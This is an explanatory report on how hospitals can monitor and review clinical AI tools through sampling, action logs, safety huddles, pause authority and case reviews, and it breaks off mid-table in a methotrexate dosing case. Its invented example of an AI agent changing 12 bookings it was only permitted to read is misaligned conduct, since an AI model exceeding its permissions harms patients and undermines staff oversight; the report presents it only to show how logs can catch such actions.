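| Share of outputs with the error | Chance of seeing one in a day (50 outputs) | Chance over 20 days (1,000 outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

Sampling works well for common errors, such as the serious ones that doctors found in 5.3% of notes in the pilot, but it is slow to find rare ones. If the hospital signs 600 notes a day and 1 in 1,000 has a dangerous error, it will sign about 12 dangerous notes in 20 days, and the pharmacist has a 37% chance of seeing none of them.

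If she reads 1,000 notes and finds no dangerous errors, the true rate may still be above zero. At a rate of 0.3%, she would have about a 5% chance of finding none, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by its size gives a quick estimate of this bound. At 600 notes a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean almost two dangerous notes every day.

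These calculations assume that failures are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the reader recognises every failure. Neither assumption is quite true. Errors often cluster in one clinic or after one update. If the pharmacist takes all her notes from an unaffected clinic, she will never see the problem, so she should sample notes from the whole hospital. She should also restart the count after each update, because 1,000 clean notes from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

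The second assumption matters even more. If she recognised only one error in four, like the doctors in Ratwani's simulations, her chance of finding at least one over 20 days would fall from 63% to 22%, and the upper bound would rise from 0.3% to 1.2%. She should do better than those doctors because her task is to look for errors, but she needs something to compare the note with, such as a recording of the visit.

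*Beyond Time Saved* suggests that doctors check about 1 in 20 of their own notes by writing a short version before they look at the AI's draft. This makes omissions easier to notice, and omissions were the more common problem in the pilot, affecting 18% of notes. At two minutes each, 50 notes a day would take 100 minutes. A small clinic that can read only ten a day would need 100 days to read 1,000.

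The reader can also add notes from riskier situations, such as first consultations or visits where the doctor changed a drug. She will probably find more errors this way, but she must count these notes separately, because they don't show how often the tool fails overall.

### Action logs of AI agents

An AI agent that manages appointments changes records, so reviewers need to know what it did as well as what it wrote. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends recording the evidence the agent used for each action, any signs of uncertainty and the rule that allowed it to act. Software can then compare the log with the agent's permissions and list every mismatch for the meeting. If an agent with permission only to read the appointment list changed 12 bookings, this check would find the changes even if the clerk who reversed them didn't report them.

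The check would miss actions that are allowed but foolish. Suppose an agent postpones a patient's appointment by a week, three weeks in a row. Each change is within its permissions, but the patient waits three weeks longer. The paper warns that risk can build up over a series of steps that each look acceptable. Reviewers should therefore sample whole tasks, because a random selection of single actions would rarely include all three postponements.

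### A one-page brief

A 15-minute meeting is too short to go through all these sources, so the technology owner can put the results on one page beforehand, under four headings. The entries below are invented examples for the hospital with a sepsis alert and a note-writer.

| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | The vendor installed a new version of the note-writer on Monday at 9 p.m. The emergency department started to use it on Tuesday. |
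| What moved | Sepsis alerts: 5 yesterday, average 8, usual range 3 to 14. Alerts with a missing blood result: 2 of 5, usually none. |
| What users flagged | 14 thumbs-down ratings from five doctors. Two concern drugs that the patient had stopped taking. No ratings from the night shift. |
| What a reader checked | 50 random notes, one with a wrong dose. The reader has checked 100 notes since the update. |

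"What changed" comes first because it can help explain the rest of the page. It should list changes to the model version, the data and the users. *Making AI Safety Routine* (Bhagavathula and Williams, 2026) recommends that each hospital keep a registry that links model versions to their clinical uses and results. The technology owner could copy recent changes from that registry.

Comparing a count with its usual range keeps reviewers from mistaking chance variation for a problem. If a hospital averages eight sepsis alerts a day and they occur independently, it will have five or fewer on about one day in five by chance alone, but two or fewer on only about one day in 70. In the example, the missing blood results deserve more attention than the drop in alerts.

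The brief should also state what nobody checked. If the person who reads the notes was ill, the entry should be "no notes read", because people may take an empty box to mean there were no errors. The chair should still ask for problems that are not in the brief, or staff may assume it is complete. No study has tested whether such a brief helps a meeting find more AI errors.

### AI-written summaries of reports

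If there are many comments, the technology owner may want an AI system to summarise them. A summary by theme is likely to keep what many people reported and leave out a problem that only one person saw, which may be the most dangerous.

Dai and colleagues had a related problem when they used software to group the 467 comments by similarity. On the first attempt, the software put 148 of them, nearly a third, into a leftover category called noise, although many clearly described safety problems. A person who read only the named groups would have missed those comments.

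The researchers were more positive about the next step, in which a language model summarised each group. They judged its summaries reasonably good, especially when the comments in a group were about similar things. For the medication group, the model's summary mentioned invented details, which the researchers' own shorter summary left out. They did not measure how often the model omitted a serious but isolated report.

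A hospital that uses such summaries should have someone read every comment that the software couldn't group, and every comment that mentions a dose, an allergy or the wrong patient. It can also test the summariser by adding an invented report of a rare, dangerous error and checking whether the summary includes it. But many hospitals will not need a summary. The 467 comments arrived over 16 months, or about one a day, and the technology owner could read them all in full before the meeting.

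## Who attends, who decides and who feels able to speak

The technology owner can collect comments, counts and log entries before the meeting, but others have to explain what these mean for patients and decide what to do. The technology owner and the staff who use the tool may also lack the authority to switch it off.

A regular review of AI systems therefore needs the roles in the table. In a small clinic, one person may have to fill several of them.

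| Role | What this person contributes | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Keeps time, asks each person for problems and stops long discussions | Every meeting |
| Recorder | Writes down each problem, the tool's version and the person responsible | Every meeting |
| Front-line user | Knows what the tool did yesterday, including errors that staff corrected without reporting them | Every meeting, from a different ward or clinic each week |
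| Technology owner | Knows about updates, settings and logs, and prepares the brief | Every meeting |
| Owner of the affected work | Knows what an error or delay does to patients, and how staff can manage without the tool | Every meeting |
| Safety or risk staff | Remember similar incidents and know which events the law requires the organisation to report | Every meeting |
| Vendor | Explains changes to the product and repairs it | On call |
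| Person with authority to restrict the system | Can limit the tool's use or switch it off | On call at any hour |

The owner of the affected work is the manager whose staff depend on the tool, such as the head of the emergency department for a sepsis alert. Joyce and colleagues call this person the business owner or champion. A hospital that develops its own tool often makes one of the developers the technology owner. A hospital that buys a tool still needs a technology owner among its own staff, and some health systems choose someone from IT.

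The vendor's staff can explain a change in the product but have little to add at a routine review, and hospital staff may speak less freely in front of a supplier. Vendors may also have little incentive to volunteer bad news. At the event that Healthcare Innovation covered, Ratwani said that contracts for electronic health records typically leave the liability with the hospital and that he saw something similar happening with AI. A hospital should therefore write into the contract how quickly the vendor must answer a safety question.

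### Separate teams to run a tool and to judge it

Joyce and colleagues recommend two teams for each clinical AI tool. The deployment team, which includes both owners, tests the tool locally and writes a plan for managing its risks. The governance team questions that plan, may propose changes, and reports to the body that oversees all of the hospital's AI. If possible, nobody should belong to both teams.

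Health systems differ on which team monitors the tool after its launch. Whichever team does it, the white paper recommends that the hospital name the people who review the monitoring results, manage version updates and make the final decisions about safety. It also recommends that the hospital name a successor when one of them changes jobs.

It also recommends a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in use. Each entry gives the tool's purpose, its intended users, the conditions of use and the person responsible for it. Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, so without such a list a nurse who has a problem with one might not know whom to call. The inventory will still miss any tool that staff use without registering, such as a chatbot on someone's phone.

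The people who deployed a tool usually know the most about it, so a review of its failures needs them. But they recommended the tool and perhaps promised that it would save time, which can lead even honest people to look for the cause elsewhere. At Davis-Besse, engineers fitted each new deposit into the explanation they already believed. A team that has spent a year on a sepsis alert may blame a missed case on a nurse who entered the blood pressure late. The team may be right, but someone with less at stake should check.

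At Duke Health, AI specialists provide this check by joining the review of a flagged event. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team look for the cause together with the tool's owners. Nicoleta Economou, who runs the governance programme and co-wrote the white paper, told the audience at the event that the reviewers then "make their own determination".

This independence is only partial, since the governance team accepted the risk plan before the launch, and a failure may reflect badly on that decision too. The white paper bases its advice on a workshop and conversations with health systems, and does not compare hospitals that have two teams with hospitals that have one. A small hospital may not have enough qualified people for two teams. It could bring in a safety nurse from an uninvolved department or exchange reviewers with a neighbouring hospital.

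Some organisations involve many disciplines before launching an AI tool but have not yet settled how to oversee it afterwards. At Bryan Health, another American health system, five groups assess proposed AI tools: clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each group has its own list of 12 questions. Joyce and colleagues report that Bryan was still working out its criteria for overseeing tools already in use.

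### What the meeting costs

If 35 people, about as many as in the Texas huddle, meet for 15 minutes five days a week, they spend 35 × 0.25 × 5 = 43.75 hours a week in total, slightly more than one full-time job. That may be reasonable for a general safety huddle, which also covers falls, drug shortages and other safety issues, but it would be hard to justify for a meeting about two AI tools.

| Arrangement | Person-hours a week |
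|---|---|
| 35 people, 15 minutes, five days | 44 |
| Six core members, 15 minutes, five days | 7.5 |
| Six core members on four days, all 35 people on the fifth | 15 |
| Two minutes on AI in an existing huddle of 35 people, five days | 6 |

The six core members are those in the first table who attend every meeting. The core group costs about a sixth as much as the full group, but it gives departments less opportunity to discover shared problems, which they could do in Texas. Changing the front-line user every week restores some of that opportunity. A weekly meeting of the full group restores more, for about twice the cost.

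People on call have to be reachable for this to work. If the pharmacist is on call, the chair should be able to get an answer from her before the meeting ends, or at least the same morning. Even then, she will only answer the questions the core group thinks to ask, so a problem with the note-writer that only she has noticed might not come up.

Adding two minutes to an existing huddle takes the least staff time and is probably best for a hospital with only a few AI tools. In any of these arrangements, preparation may take longer than the meeting. The pharmacist who reads 50 notes a day at two minutes each spends more than eight hours a week on them, which is more than the whole core group spends in its meetings.

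### The authority gradient and United Airlines Flight 173

Even when the right people attend, they may not say what they know. One reason is the authority gradient, a difference in rank that makes junior people reluctant to contradict senior ones. Airlines began to address this problem after several accidents, including the 1978 crash of United Airlines Flight 173.

When the crew lowered the landing gear, they felt an unusual thump, and the lights that confirm the main gear's position did not come on. The plane circled for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, followed the crew's conversation on the cockpit recorder. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the crew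 knew at about 5:49 p.m. that they had 5,000 pounds of fuel. The plane was burning about 220 pounds a minute, so they had about 23 minutes left.

The captain then asked the flight engineer to calculate the landing figures for another 15 minutes of flight, with three or four thousand pounds of fuel remaining. The engineer replied, "Not enough," and warned that 15 minutes would leave them low on fuel. But he gave the captain the figures, and the captain told him to tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds. Later the first officer asked about the fuel again, and the engineer said they had 3,000 pounds. Soon afterwards the captain sent the engineer to the cabin to check on the preparations.

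When the first officer said they were about to lose an engine, the captain asked, "Why?" The first officer repeated the warning, the captain asked again, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." The plane crashed in a wooded suburb at about 6:15 p.m. Ten people died, including the flight engineer.

The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the captain, who focused on the landing gear and failed to respond properly to the low fuel and to his crew's remarks about it. It found that the other two flight crew members contributed because they either didn't fully grasp how critical the fuel was or didn't get their concern across. The airline's manual already required crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice, but this written duty to speak was not enough.

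The crew did mention fuel, but they gave the amount in pounds, and nobody told the captain how many minutes they had left until it was too late to reach the airport. The same can happen at a review of AI tools. A chair who could easily pass over "The sepsis alerts seem slow" can see why the delay matters if the speaker says, "The alerts take 40 minutes, and we need them within 15."

### What crew training changed

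NASA held a workshop on these problems in 1979, and United Airlines started the first comprehensive American training programme in 1981. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes how the early courses tried to make junior crew members more assertive and captains less authoritarian. Some courses included full simulator flights, where crews could practise speaking up without risk. Some pilots resisted the courses and called them "charm school", partly because many of the exercises had nothing to do with flying.

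Nobody can tell from accident rates whether the training works, because crashes are too rare and the courses vary too much. Observers have therefore watched crews on ordinary flights, where pilots faced no consequences for performing poorly. They found that the training changed behaviour when it included simulator practice and regular refreshers. Attitudes also improved, but had slipped again in surveys several years later, even among pilots who had taken refreshers. A small group of pilots at every airline rejected the ideas altogether, and extra training did little to change their minds.

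Courses also worked less well when an airline bought them from another company. In some countries they clashed with the national culture, because junior people there considered it disrespectful to question a superior. Helmreich and colleagues add that pilots from such cultures were more likely to rely on cockpit automation without questioning it. Similarly, hospital staff who hesitate to contradict a senior doctor might also hesitate to override a recommendation from the hospital's official AI tool.

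Expectations in the cockpit have changed since 1978. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes air safety, writes that airlines no longer expect first officers to keep silent, and that captains are supposed to encourage the crew's input. This change took many years of repeated training. A hospital that gives its staff a one-hour course before the first review meeting should expect a much smaller change.

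### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can raise a problem or admit an error without being punished or humiliated. Unlike confidence, it is a property of the team, so the same nurse may speak freely on one ward and stay silent on another. It also differs from friendliness, since people in a close group may avoid disagreeing with each other. In a hospital study by the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson, nurses on one team said they were never afraid to tell their manager about a mistake, while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

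In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) tested whether teams behave differently when their members believe it is safe to take risks. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an American office furniture maker. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and reported how often their team sought feedback and looked for ways to improve its work. Managers outside the team who received its work also rated the team.

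Teams with more psychological safety engaged in more of this learning behaviour. The correlation was 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match) when team members rated both. That may be too high, because people who like their team may answer every question favourably, but the correlation was still 0.60 when outside managers rated the learning. The managers also gave higher performance ratings to teams that learned more. Once Edmondson took learning into account, psychological safety had no significant separate link with performance. Psychological safety therefore seems to improve performance by helping teams learn, though a survey at a single time cannot rule out that success made the teams feel safe.

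Rank also affects how safe people feel speaking up. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, surveyed staff in 23 newborn intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Of the people they contacted, 46% replied, including 100 doctors, 998 nurses and 131 respiratory therapists. Doctors felt safest speaking up, followed by nurses and then therapists. The study's correlations imply that doctors scored a little over half a point higher than the others on a seven-point scale.

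The gap varied a great deal between units. It was smaller where nurses and therapists described the senior doctors as inclusive, meaning that the doctors invited other people's views and showed that they valued them. Staff in units with inclusive leaders felt safer overall and reported more interest in improving care. Nembhard and Edmondson left the doctors' own answers out of the inclusiveness score because leaders may overestimate how welcoming they are.

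All 23 units had joined a project to improve their care, and newborn care depends unusually on teamwork, so other departments may have wider gaps. The study also didn't test whether a unit becomes safer when a doctor learns to be more inclusive. Nembhard and Edmondson cite a 2004 study by Boyle and Kochinda, in which nurse and physician leaders in intensive care took 23.5 hours of communication training. Afterwards, their staff rated leadership and communication higher. This supports training leaders as well as the people below them, though 23.5 hours is a lot of training for a 15-minute meeting.

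### Ways to get people to speak

The studies above suggest why people stay silent, but hospitals also need to know whether huddles make them speak more. Lee, Dahinten and colleagues (2023), in *A Safety Huddle Intervention in In-Patient Surgical Units*, introduced daily huddles on four surgical wards of a hospital in Seoul. They chose South Korea partly because most research on huddles came from Western countries, and Korean nurses may find it hard to contradict even an older nurse. The four ward managers took two workshops of two hours each on leading huddles, and the nurses took two of one hour each. The huddles then ran at 7:30 every morning for 12 weeks, with coaching visits from the researchers.

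Scores from the 89 nurses who answered both surveys improved significantly on six of nine measures. The nurses said they made more suggestions and spoke up more about harmful practices, and they rated their wards as safer. However, their rating of how easy the ward made it to speak up did not rise significantly. Two nurses wrote that less experienced colleagues now felt more able to speak, even to senior staff.

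The study had no control group, the managers had volunteered, and all the results were the nurses' own opinions. It also tested the workshops, coaching and huddles together, so nobody can tell which helped. Only nurses took part, and one complained that doctors interrupted the huddles. We can therefore learn little from the results about whether a nurse will contradict a doctor, and even less about whether a nurse will contradict an engineer.

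Several techniques could make this easier at a review of AI tools. Lee and colleagues did not test any of them separately, so the case for each depends mostly on the research on rank and on experience in other fields.

Junior people can speak first. A nurse who saw a problem with an update can then report what happened without having to contradict a medical director who has just said that it went smoothly. Nembhard and Edmondson cite research in which people of lower status spoke less and left decisions to others, which makes this order sensible. But an order based openly on seniority may embarrass people, so the chair could always begin with the front-line user and end with the most senior person.

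A standing question to each role can bring out what only one person knows. Edmondson cites research showing that groups mostly discuss information that all their members already share. The questions could be as follows:

- **Front-line user:** "What did you correct or do by hand yesterday?"
- **Technology owner:** "What changed, and what could you not check?"
- **Owner of the affected work:** "Who would be harmed first if this got worse?"
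- **Safety or risk staff:** "Have we seen this before under another name?"

In an interview with the AAMC, the association that represents American medical schools, Edmondson recommends asking specific questions, such as "What did you see last night?" She also advises leaders to admit that they might miss something. In *Three Ways to Create Psychological Safety in Health Care*, she suggests reminding staff why their work matters. This is expert advice based on her research, but she did not test these techniques separately in her 1999 or 2006 studies.

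Set phrases help people speak up when they know something is wrong but don't want to sound rude. One for AI tools would be "I have a safety concern", followed by the problem, its likely effect and a request. A reviewer might say, "I have a safety concern. The note-writer has listed the wrong dose twice since Monday. A patient could take ten times too much, and I want us to stop using it for prescriptions today." The chair must then log the concern before anyone argues with it. People will need to practise using the phrase. Several airlines have added specific crew behaviours to their checklists, but Helmreich and colleagues found that many pilots skipped recommended steps for cockpit automation on ordinary flights.

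Thanks matter because people watch how the chair treats whoever spoke last. Nembhard and Edmondson argue that an invitation to speak soon loses its effect if a useful report gets a cold response. Their survey measured invitation and appreciation together, so it cannot show the effect of thanks alone. Responding well is hardest when the report is a false alarm. If a nurse reports duplicate alerts and the cause is a setting on her own screen, the chair should thank her just as they would for a useful report, because the next report may be about a real fault.

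A private channel, such as the drop boxes at some nuclear plants, lets people report what they will not say in front of a group. Duke Health has an inbox where staff can tell the governance team about AI problems that aren't safety events. The safety officer could read private messages the day before a review meeting and present the problems without naming the senders. If a message is anonymous, nobody can ask the sender which patient or version it concerns. A named but confidential message avoids this, though a hospital usually cannot offer the legal protection that airline employees have when they report problems.

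### Senior people at the meeting

A senior leader at the meeting can assign staff, spend money or switch off a tool on the spot, but their presence may also stop a nurse from speaking. This trade-off doesn't arise in many huddles. In Yorkshire, for example, senior clinicians rarely led them.

The survey of newborn units suggests that a leader's behaviour matters more than whether the leader attends. Senior doctors worked in all 23 units, yet the gap in psychological safety varied widely from unit to unit. An organisation with an inclusive medical director would therefore lose more than it gained by excluding her from reviews. But few organisations can quickly change how a senior person behaves, and airlines' experience suggests that training doesn't reach everyone.

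It may be easier for the organisation to give the chair or the technology owner written permission to pause a tool without asking anyone. The medical director then doesn't have to attend each day, and can come to the weekly meeting of the full group and speak last. This works only if the organisation supports the first person who uses the permission. If the chair pauses a popular tool for a morning, finds nothing wrong and gets a reprimand, the next chair will ask the director first. An organisation unwilling to delegate the decision should have a senior person at every meeting, because otherwise the group can share information but can't decide to pause a tool.

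The log can help show whether a leader silences people, if the recorder notes the role of whoever raised each problem. Suppose the medical director attends on Mondays and Thursdays. Over four weeks, nurses raise three problems in the eight meetings she attends (about 0.4 per meeting) and 14 in the 12 she misses (about 1.2 per meeting). Monday's meeting covers the weekend, so it should have more problems than the others. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but they are a good reason to ask the nurses in private.

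The chair's absence can also cause trouble. One of the Seoul nurses said her ward had no plan for days when the manager couldn't lead the huddle. A deputy from another profession would solve this and also show the group that the meeting doesn't belong to one department.

### Rank in AI teams

In a hospital, rank mostly follows profession, and staff know that a surgeon outranks a therapist. Rank is less clear among people who build or operate AI systems. Commercial staff may have the most influence because they bring in revenue, or engineers may because others depend on them to explain how the system works. Safety staff may have impressive titles but little influence if colleagues know them mainly as the people who delay releases.

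The studies described here did not examine AI teams. The closest comparison is the furniture company Edmondson studied, where people from engineering, marketing and finance developed products together in teams. A member of one such team said colleagues had wanted to carry out a management assignment without questioning it, because they feared a reprimand. Team type made no significant difference to learning once Edmondson accounted for psychological safety and the team's confidence in its own ability. That is mildly encouraging for other technical teams, but only five of the 53 teams she recruited developed products.

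Engineers can be on the lower side of the gradient too. The University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations* describes the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha, who was worried about damage to the space shuttle Columbia before it broke up in 2003. Asked later why he had not spoken up at a meeting, he said that he was "too low down" and that the manager in charge was "way up here", holding his hand above his head.

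Members of AI teams also differ in the kind of evidence they can bring. An engineer may have a chart showing that the new version scores better on every test, while a tester has only an impression that its answers are odd. The team will usually favour the chart, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o although some testers had doubts about its behaviour. The same can happen in a hospital when a nurse reports two strange alerts and a data scientist replies that the model is 95% accurate. Both may be right, because a model with that accuracy still makes errors, and the nurse may have seen the first errors of a new kind.

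The chair can reduce this imbalance by treating an unexplained worry as something to investigate. The nurse's two alerts go into the log, and the data scientist checks how many others look the same, without anyone first having to prove or admit that the tool is failing. When deciding on a release, the group could also hear from the safety staff before the commercial staff present the launch date, because objecting is much harder when customers already know the date.

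## From a reported problem to a completed correction

A problem in the huddle's log still has to reach someone who can correct it. At AnMed Health, according to the Joint Commission, 15 to 20 people meet after the daily call with the chief executive and decide who will look into each problem. One call revealed that 130 patients had names identical or similar to another patient's. AnMed then issued a name alert, which triggers extra steps to prevent mix-ups.

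The Joint Commission notes that some problems, such as bad weather, may need immediate action, while others, such as infusion pumps that keep failing, may need investigation first. An AI error often needs both, because the hospital may have to limit the tool right away even if finding out why it failed takes weeks.

### One problem from report to closure

In the earlier example, an AI agent changed 12 bookings it was only allowed to read. The clerk who restored them reports the changes at Tuesday's huddle. The table shows what happens to this invented report until it is closed.

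| Step | What the hospital has to settle | The 12 changed bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | How much harm could this do, how far has it spread, and could it happen again today? | High priority, because the agent might also be able to cancel an operation |
| Owner | Who answers for the problem until it is closed? | The technology owner |
| Deadlines | When must the restriction be in place, and when the correction? | Restriction by noon, correction within 14 days |
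| Interim restriction | What limits the harm in the meantime? | IT removes the agent's access to the booking system, and clerks look up appointments themselves |
| Correction | What change removes the cause? | The vendor gives the agent an account that cannot edit bookings |
| Check | How will the hospital know that it worked? | A tester asks the agent to change dummy bookings, and software compares its log with its permissions for 30 days |
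| Report back | Who tells the person who raised it? | The technology owner tells the clerk and asks if she has seen any more changes |

Whoever triages the report should rate how much harm the failure could do and how likely it is to recur. That person also needs to find out how far the failure has spread, because an AI system may have made the same error many times when only one case has been reported. The clerk found 12 changed bookings in her own clinic, but a check of the agent's action log might find another 40 elsewhere.

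The owner should be one named person, not a department. She has to chase the vendor and escalate the problem if the vendor stops replying, but she doesn't have to repair the agent herself. Joyce and colleagues report that at Duke Health, the tool's clinical and technical owners carry out the correction, while a clinical reviewer records the severity, the cause and the steps taken, even if nobody came to harm.

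Restricting the agent and repairing its permissions need separate deadlines. IT can remove the agent's access in an hour, but the vendor may take weeks to make the repair. With only one deadline, the hospital might wait too long to restrict the agent, or restrict it and then forget the repair.

In their white paper, Joyce and colleagues list possible restrictions, including a second check by a person, a different step in the workflow and a temporary limit on use. The hospital should prefer one that still works when people are busy. Removing the agent's access stops the changes at once, whereas a notice asking clerks to look out for odd bookings works only if they have time to look.

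A pharmacist can check a correction to an AI note-writer by reading a random sample of new notes, but a small sample proves little. If the error used to appear in 1 of every 100 notes, she has to read about 300 without finding it before she can be fairly confident that the correction helped. For a rarer error, it's quicker to repeatedly give the tool the input that caused it.

The last step, reporting back to the person who raised the problem, is easy to skip. Intermountain Healthcare's *Daily huddle process gets national attention for enabling fast, coordinated actions* (2021) describes how this large American health system keeps its huddle assignments in an action register and closes each one when the person who first escalated the problem has received a follow-up report. Reporting back also helps to check the correction, because the clerk may know that the bookings are still changing.

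### Huddles in tiers

The owner of a problem may lack the money or authority to solve it. Tiered huddles are a fast way to escalate such problems. They are a series of short meetings on the same morning, in which each level of an organisation passes the problems it cannot resolve to the level above.

Intermountain introduced tiered huddles across its 23 hospitals and 170 clinics in April 2017. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *A Daily Practice to Improve Your Hospital's Effectiveness* (2019), more than 1,500 huddles of front-line staff and their managers begin at 8:45 a.m. About 170 huddles, mainly of hospital and clinic directors, follow at 9:00. The sixth and highest tier, the senior leadership team, meets at 10:00, so a problem can get from a ward to the top of the organisation in 75 minutes.

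Cleveland Clinic also uses six tiers of huddles, and had more than 77,000 employees when its chief executive described them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The 15-minute meeting that transformed Cleveland Clinic*, the first four tiers run from a unit's staff and their manager up to the hospital's president. Leaders from all the hospitals attend the fifth, and the chief executive and the operations council attend the sixth at 11 a.m. In Cleveland Clinic's *Empowering leadership through focused discussions*, a nursing director says she delegates problems to the managers in the room and asks them for follow-up the next day.

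Information travels between the tiers because at least one person from each huddle also attends the next one up. *Preserving Organizational Resilience, Patient Safety, and Staff Retention during COVID-19*, an article on healthcare workers' psychological safety, calls these people "boundary spanners". For an AI problem, they should bring the log entry, since the tool's version is easily lost in five retellings.

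Each tier has to resolve most of the problems it hears about. If each of Intermountain's 1,500 front-line huddles raised one problem and each of the five tiers below the top resolved three-quarters of its problems, one or two would reach the executives (1,500 × 0.25^5 ≈ 1.5). If each tier resolved only half, 47 would reach them, far too many to discuss in 15 minutes.

At Cleveland Clinic, a team escalates a problem if it cannot deal with it alone. This filter can hide AI errors, because a doctor who finds a wrong drug in an AI-drafted note can just delete it. If doctors at 30 clinics do this on the same morning, nobody higher up learns that the AI tool is failing at all of them. NAHQ's *Tiered Safety Huddle*, from an American association for health care quality, describes a health system with a better rule. Its staff escalate serious safety events, problems they lack the resources to solve,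 and local lessons that others could use. A hospital could add to this list any AI error that might have caused serious harm, even if staff have already corrected it.

Tiers can also give a health system more influence over its vendors. Intermountain's huddles revealed problems with how vendors shipped spare parts for imaging machines. The vendors changed their practice, and repairs became faster for their other customers too. An AI vendor may likewise take a fault more seriously when one customer reports it from 20 hospitals at once.

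The published results come mostly from the health systems themselves. Intermountain resolved more than 540 action items in less than two years, or at least one every working day. But the association does not say how many items were opened, so the share resolved is unknown. Cleveland Clinic says that many problems are resolved within 24 hours but does not give a number. That may be realistic for a missing wheelchair, but a hospital usually has to wait longer for a vendor to retrain a model.

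Tiered huddles may also create more follow-up work. *The Effect of a System-Level Tiered Huddle System* (2022) examined a health system with four hospitals and 238 clinics. After the huddles began, staff filed about 778 more safety reports a month, or roughly 26 a day. The true increase is uncertain, partly because the comparison period began in February 2020, just before COVID-19 disrupted ordinary care. The 95% confidence interval runs from 311 to 1,245 a month, and even the lower end would mean about ten more reports a day to sort.

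### Problems that cannot wait for a meeting

Tiered huddles handle problems quickly only on the mornings they meet. Mathias (2019) reports in the magazine *OR Manager* that the leaders of one set of huddles considered weekend meetings but decided against them. Monday's huddles are longer because they also cover the weekend's problems. Staff therefore need another way to report problems that can't wait until Monday, such as an AI tool that starts to list wrong doses on Friday evening.

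For the urgent phone number to work, a second person has to be on call in case the first doesn't pick up. The authority to pause a tool should also be in writing, because at 2 a.m. there may be no time to work out whose permission to ask. For the note-writer, the authority could read as follows:

> The on-call safety officer, the technology owner and the chair of the huddle may each pause the note-writer, in one clinic or everywhere, without asking anyone. Whoever pauses it must tell the affected clinics within 15 minutes. Doctors will then write their own notes.

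Staff need another way to do the work when an AI system is switched off. In the medical journal *JAMA*, Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh advise hospitals to develop procedures for switching off a malfunctioning AI system and returning smoothly to manual work, as summarised in Medical Dialogues' *Recommendations for Safe Implementation of AI in Real World Clinical Setting*. They drew on expert opinion, literature reviews and experience with health software, according to UTHealth Houston's *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA*. The easiest way to test such a procedure is a drill in which a ward works without the tool for an hour.

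Pausing a tool is not always the safest choice. If an update makes a sepsis alert send every warning twice, switching it off could do more harm than the duplicates. The person on call should also be able to restrict the tool to certain wards or uses, or roll it back to an earlier version. A rollback keeps the tool available, but it is possible only if the vendor still offers the old version and the other software still works with it. The hospital should ask the vendor about both in advance.

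There is much less published advice on who may restart a tool. Joyce and colleagues come closest, noting that a change to a tool or its risk plan may require a new review. A sensible rule would let one person stop the tool but require several to restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the original error across the whole hospital, while a mistaken pause usually adds only some hours of manual work. To restart the tool, the technology owner would present the test results, the manager whose staff depend on the tool would confirm that they are ready, and someone from the governance team would decide.

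If restarting a paused tool takes weeks, people will hesitate to pause one that their colleagues like. The governance team could promise a decision within one working day of receiving the test results. It should also have to explain any refusal, so the technology owner knows what to test next.

The hospital must also report some problems to people outside it. The Victorian Department of Health's *Artificial Intelligence in Victorian Public Health Services* lists a June 2026 document on when and how public health services in the Australian state should escalate AI problems to the department. Legal deadlines elsewhere may also start on the day of the event, so the on-call safety officer needs a list of whom to notify.

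### The AI Morbidity and Mortality framework

A pause limits the harm but doesn't explain the failure. For that, a hospital needs a case review, and Mui and colleagues propose the most detailed method for clinical AI. Their framework, AI Morbidity and Mortality, has five steps:

1. Someone detects an error, a near miss or an unsafe way of working, through a report, a chart review, monitoring or an audit.
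2. The clinician fills in a standard intake form.
3. The hospital preserves the evidence.
4. A group from several disciplines reviews and classifies the event.
5. The group assigns corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline, and follows them up.

The intake form covers only what a clinician can know. An investigator adds the technical facts later, including the tool's owner, its exact version and settings, and whether the hospital had approved this use. The investigator also asks where the input data came from, whether monitoring should have caught the failure, and whether the hospital can correct it alone or needs the vendor's help.

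The third step is the most urgent. The hospital needs to save the prompt or other input, the output, the version, the user's role, what the screen showed and any logs. Someone should save these on the day of the report, before the review group agrees to take the case, because the tool may soon behave differently.

Mui and colleagues don't let missing evidence stop a review. If the vendor cannot say which version was running, the group records this as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness that needs its own correction. This is practical because a vendor that keeps poor logs could otherwise avoid most reviews.

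The reviewers trace where the risk entered and how it spread, from the patient's data through the AI's output and its display on screen to what the clinician did. They don't have to decide whether to blame the AI or the clinician. They then classify the event by its trigger (the condition that exposed the weakness), mechanism (how the AI or the workflow around it produced the risk), clinical pathway (the effect on care) and corrective action (what the hospital will change).

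Separating the trigger from the mechanism helps reviewers find more than one correction. In one of the framework's examples, the tool rates an urgent patient as less urgent after a bystander says something reassuring. The bystander's remark is the trigger, and the mechanism is that the tool gives it too much weight. The hospital can't prevent such remarks, but it can test the tool with similar ones and add a rule that sends patients with certain symptoms to a clinician regardless of what anyone says.

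### The methotrexate case

The framework's first worked case involves the invented patient who asks for a methotrexate refill. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, gave the recommendation. The table shows a shortened version of the completed form.

| Intake field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case title | Methotrexate daily-versus-weekly dosing error |
| Report source | Clinician report |
| Setting | Primary care, new patient |
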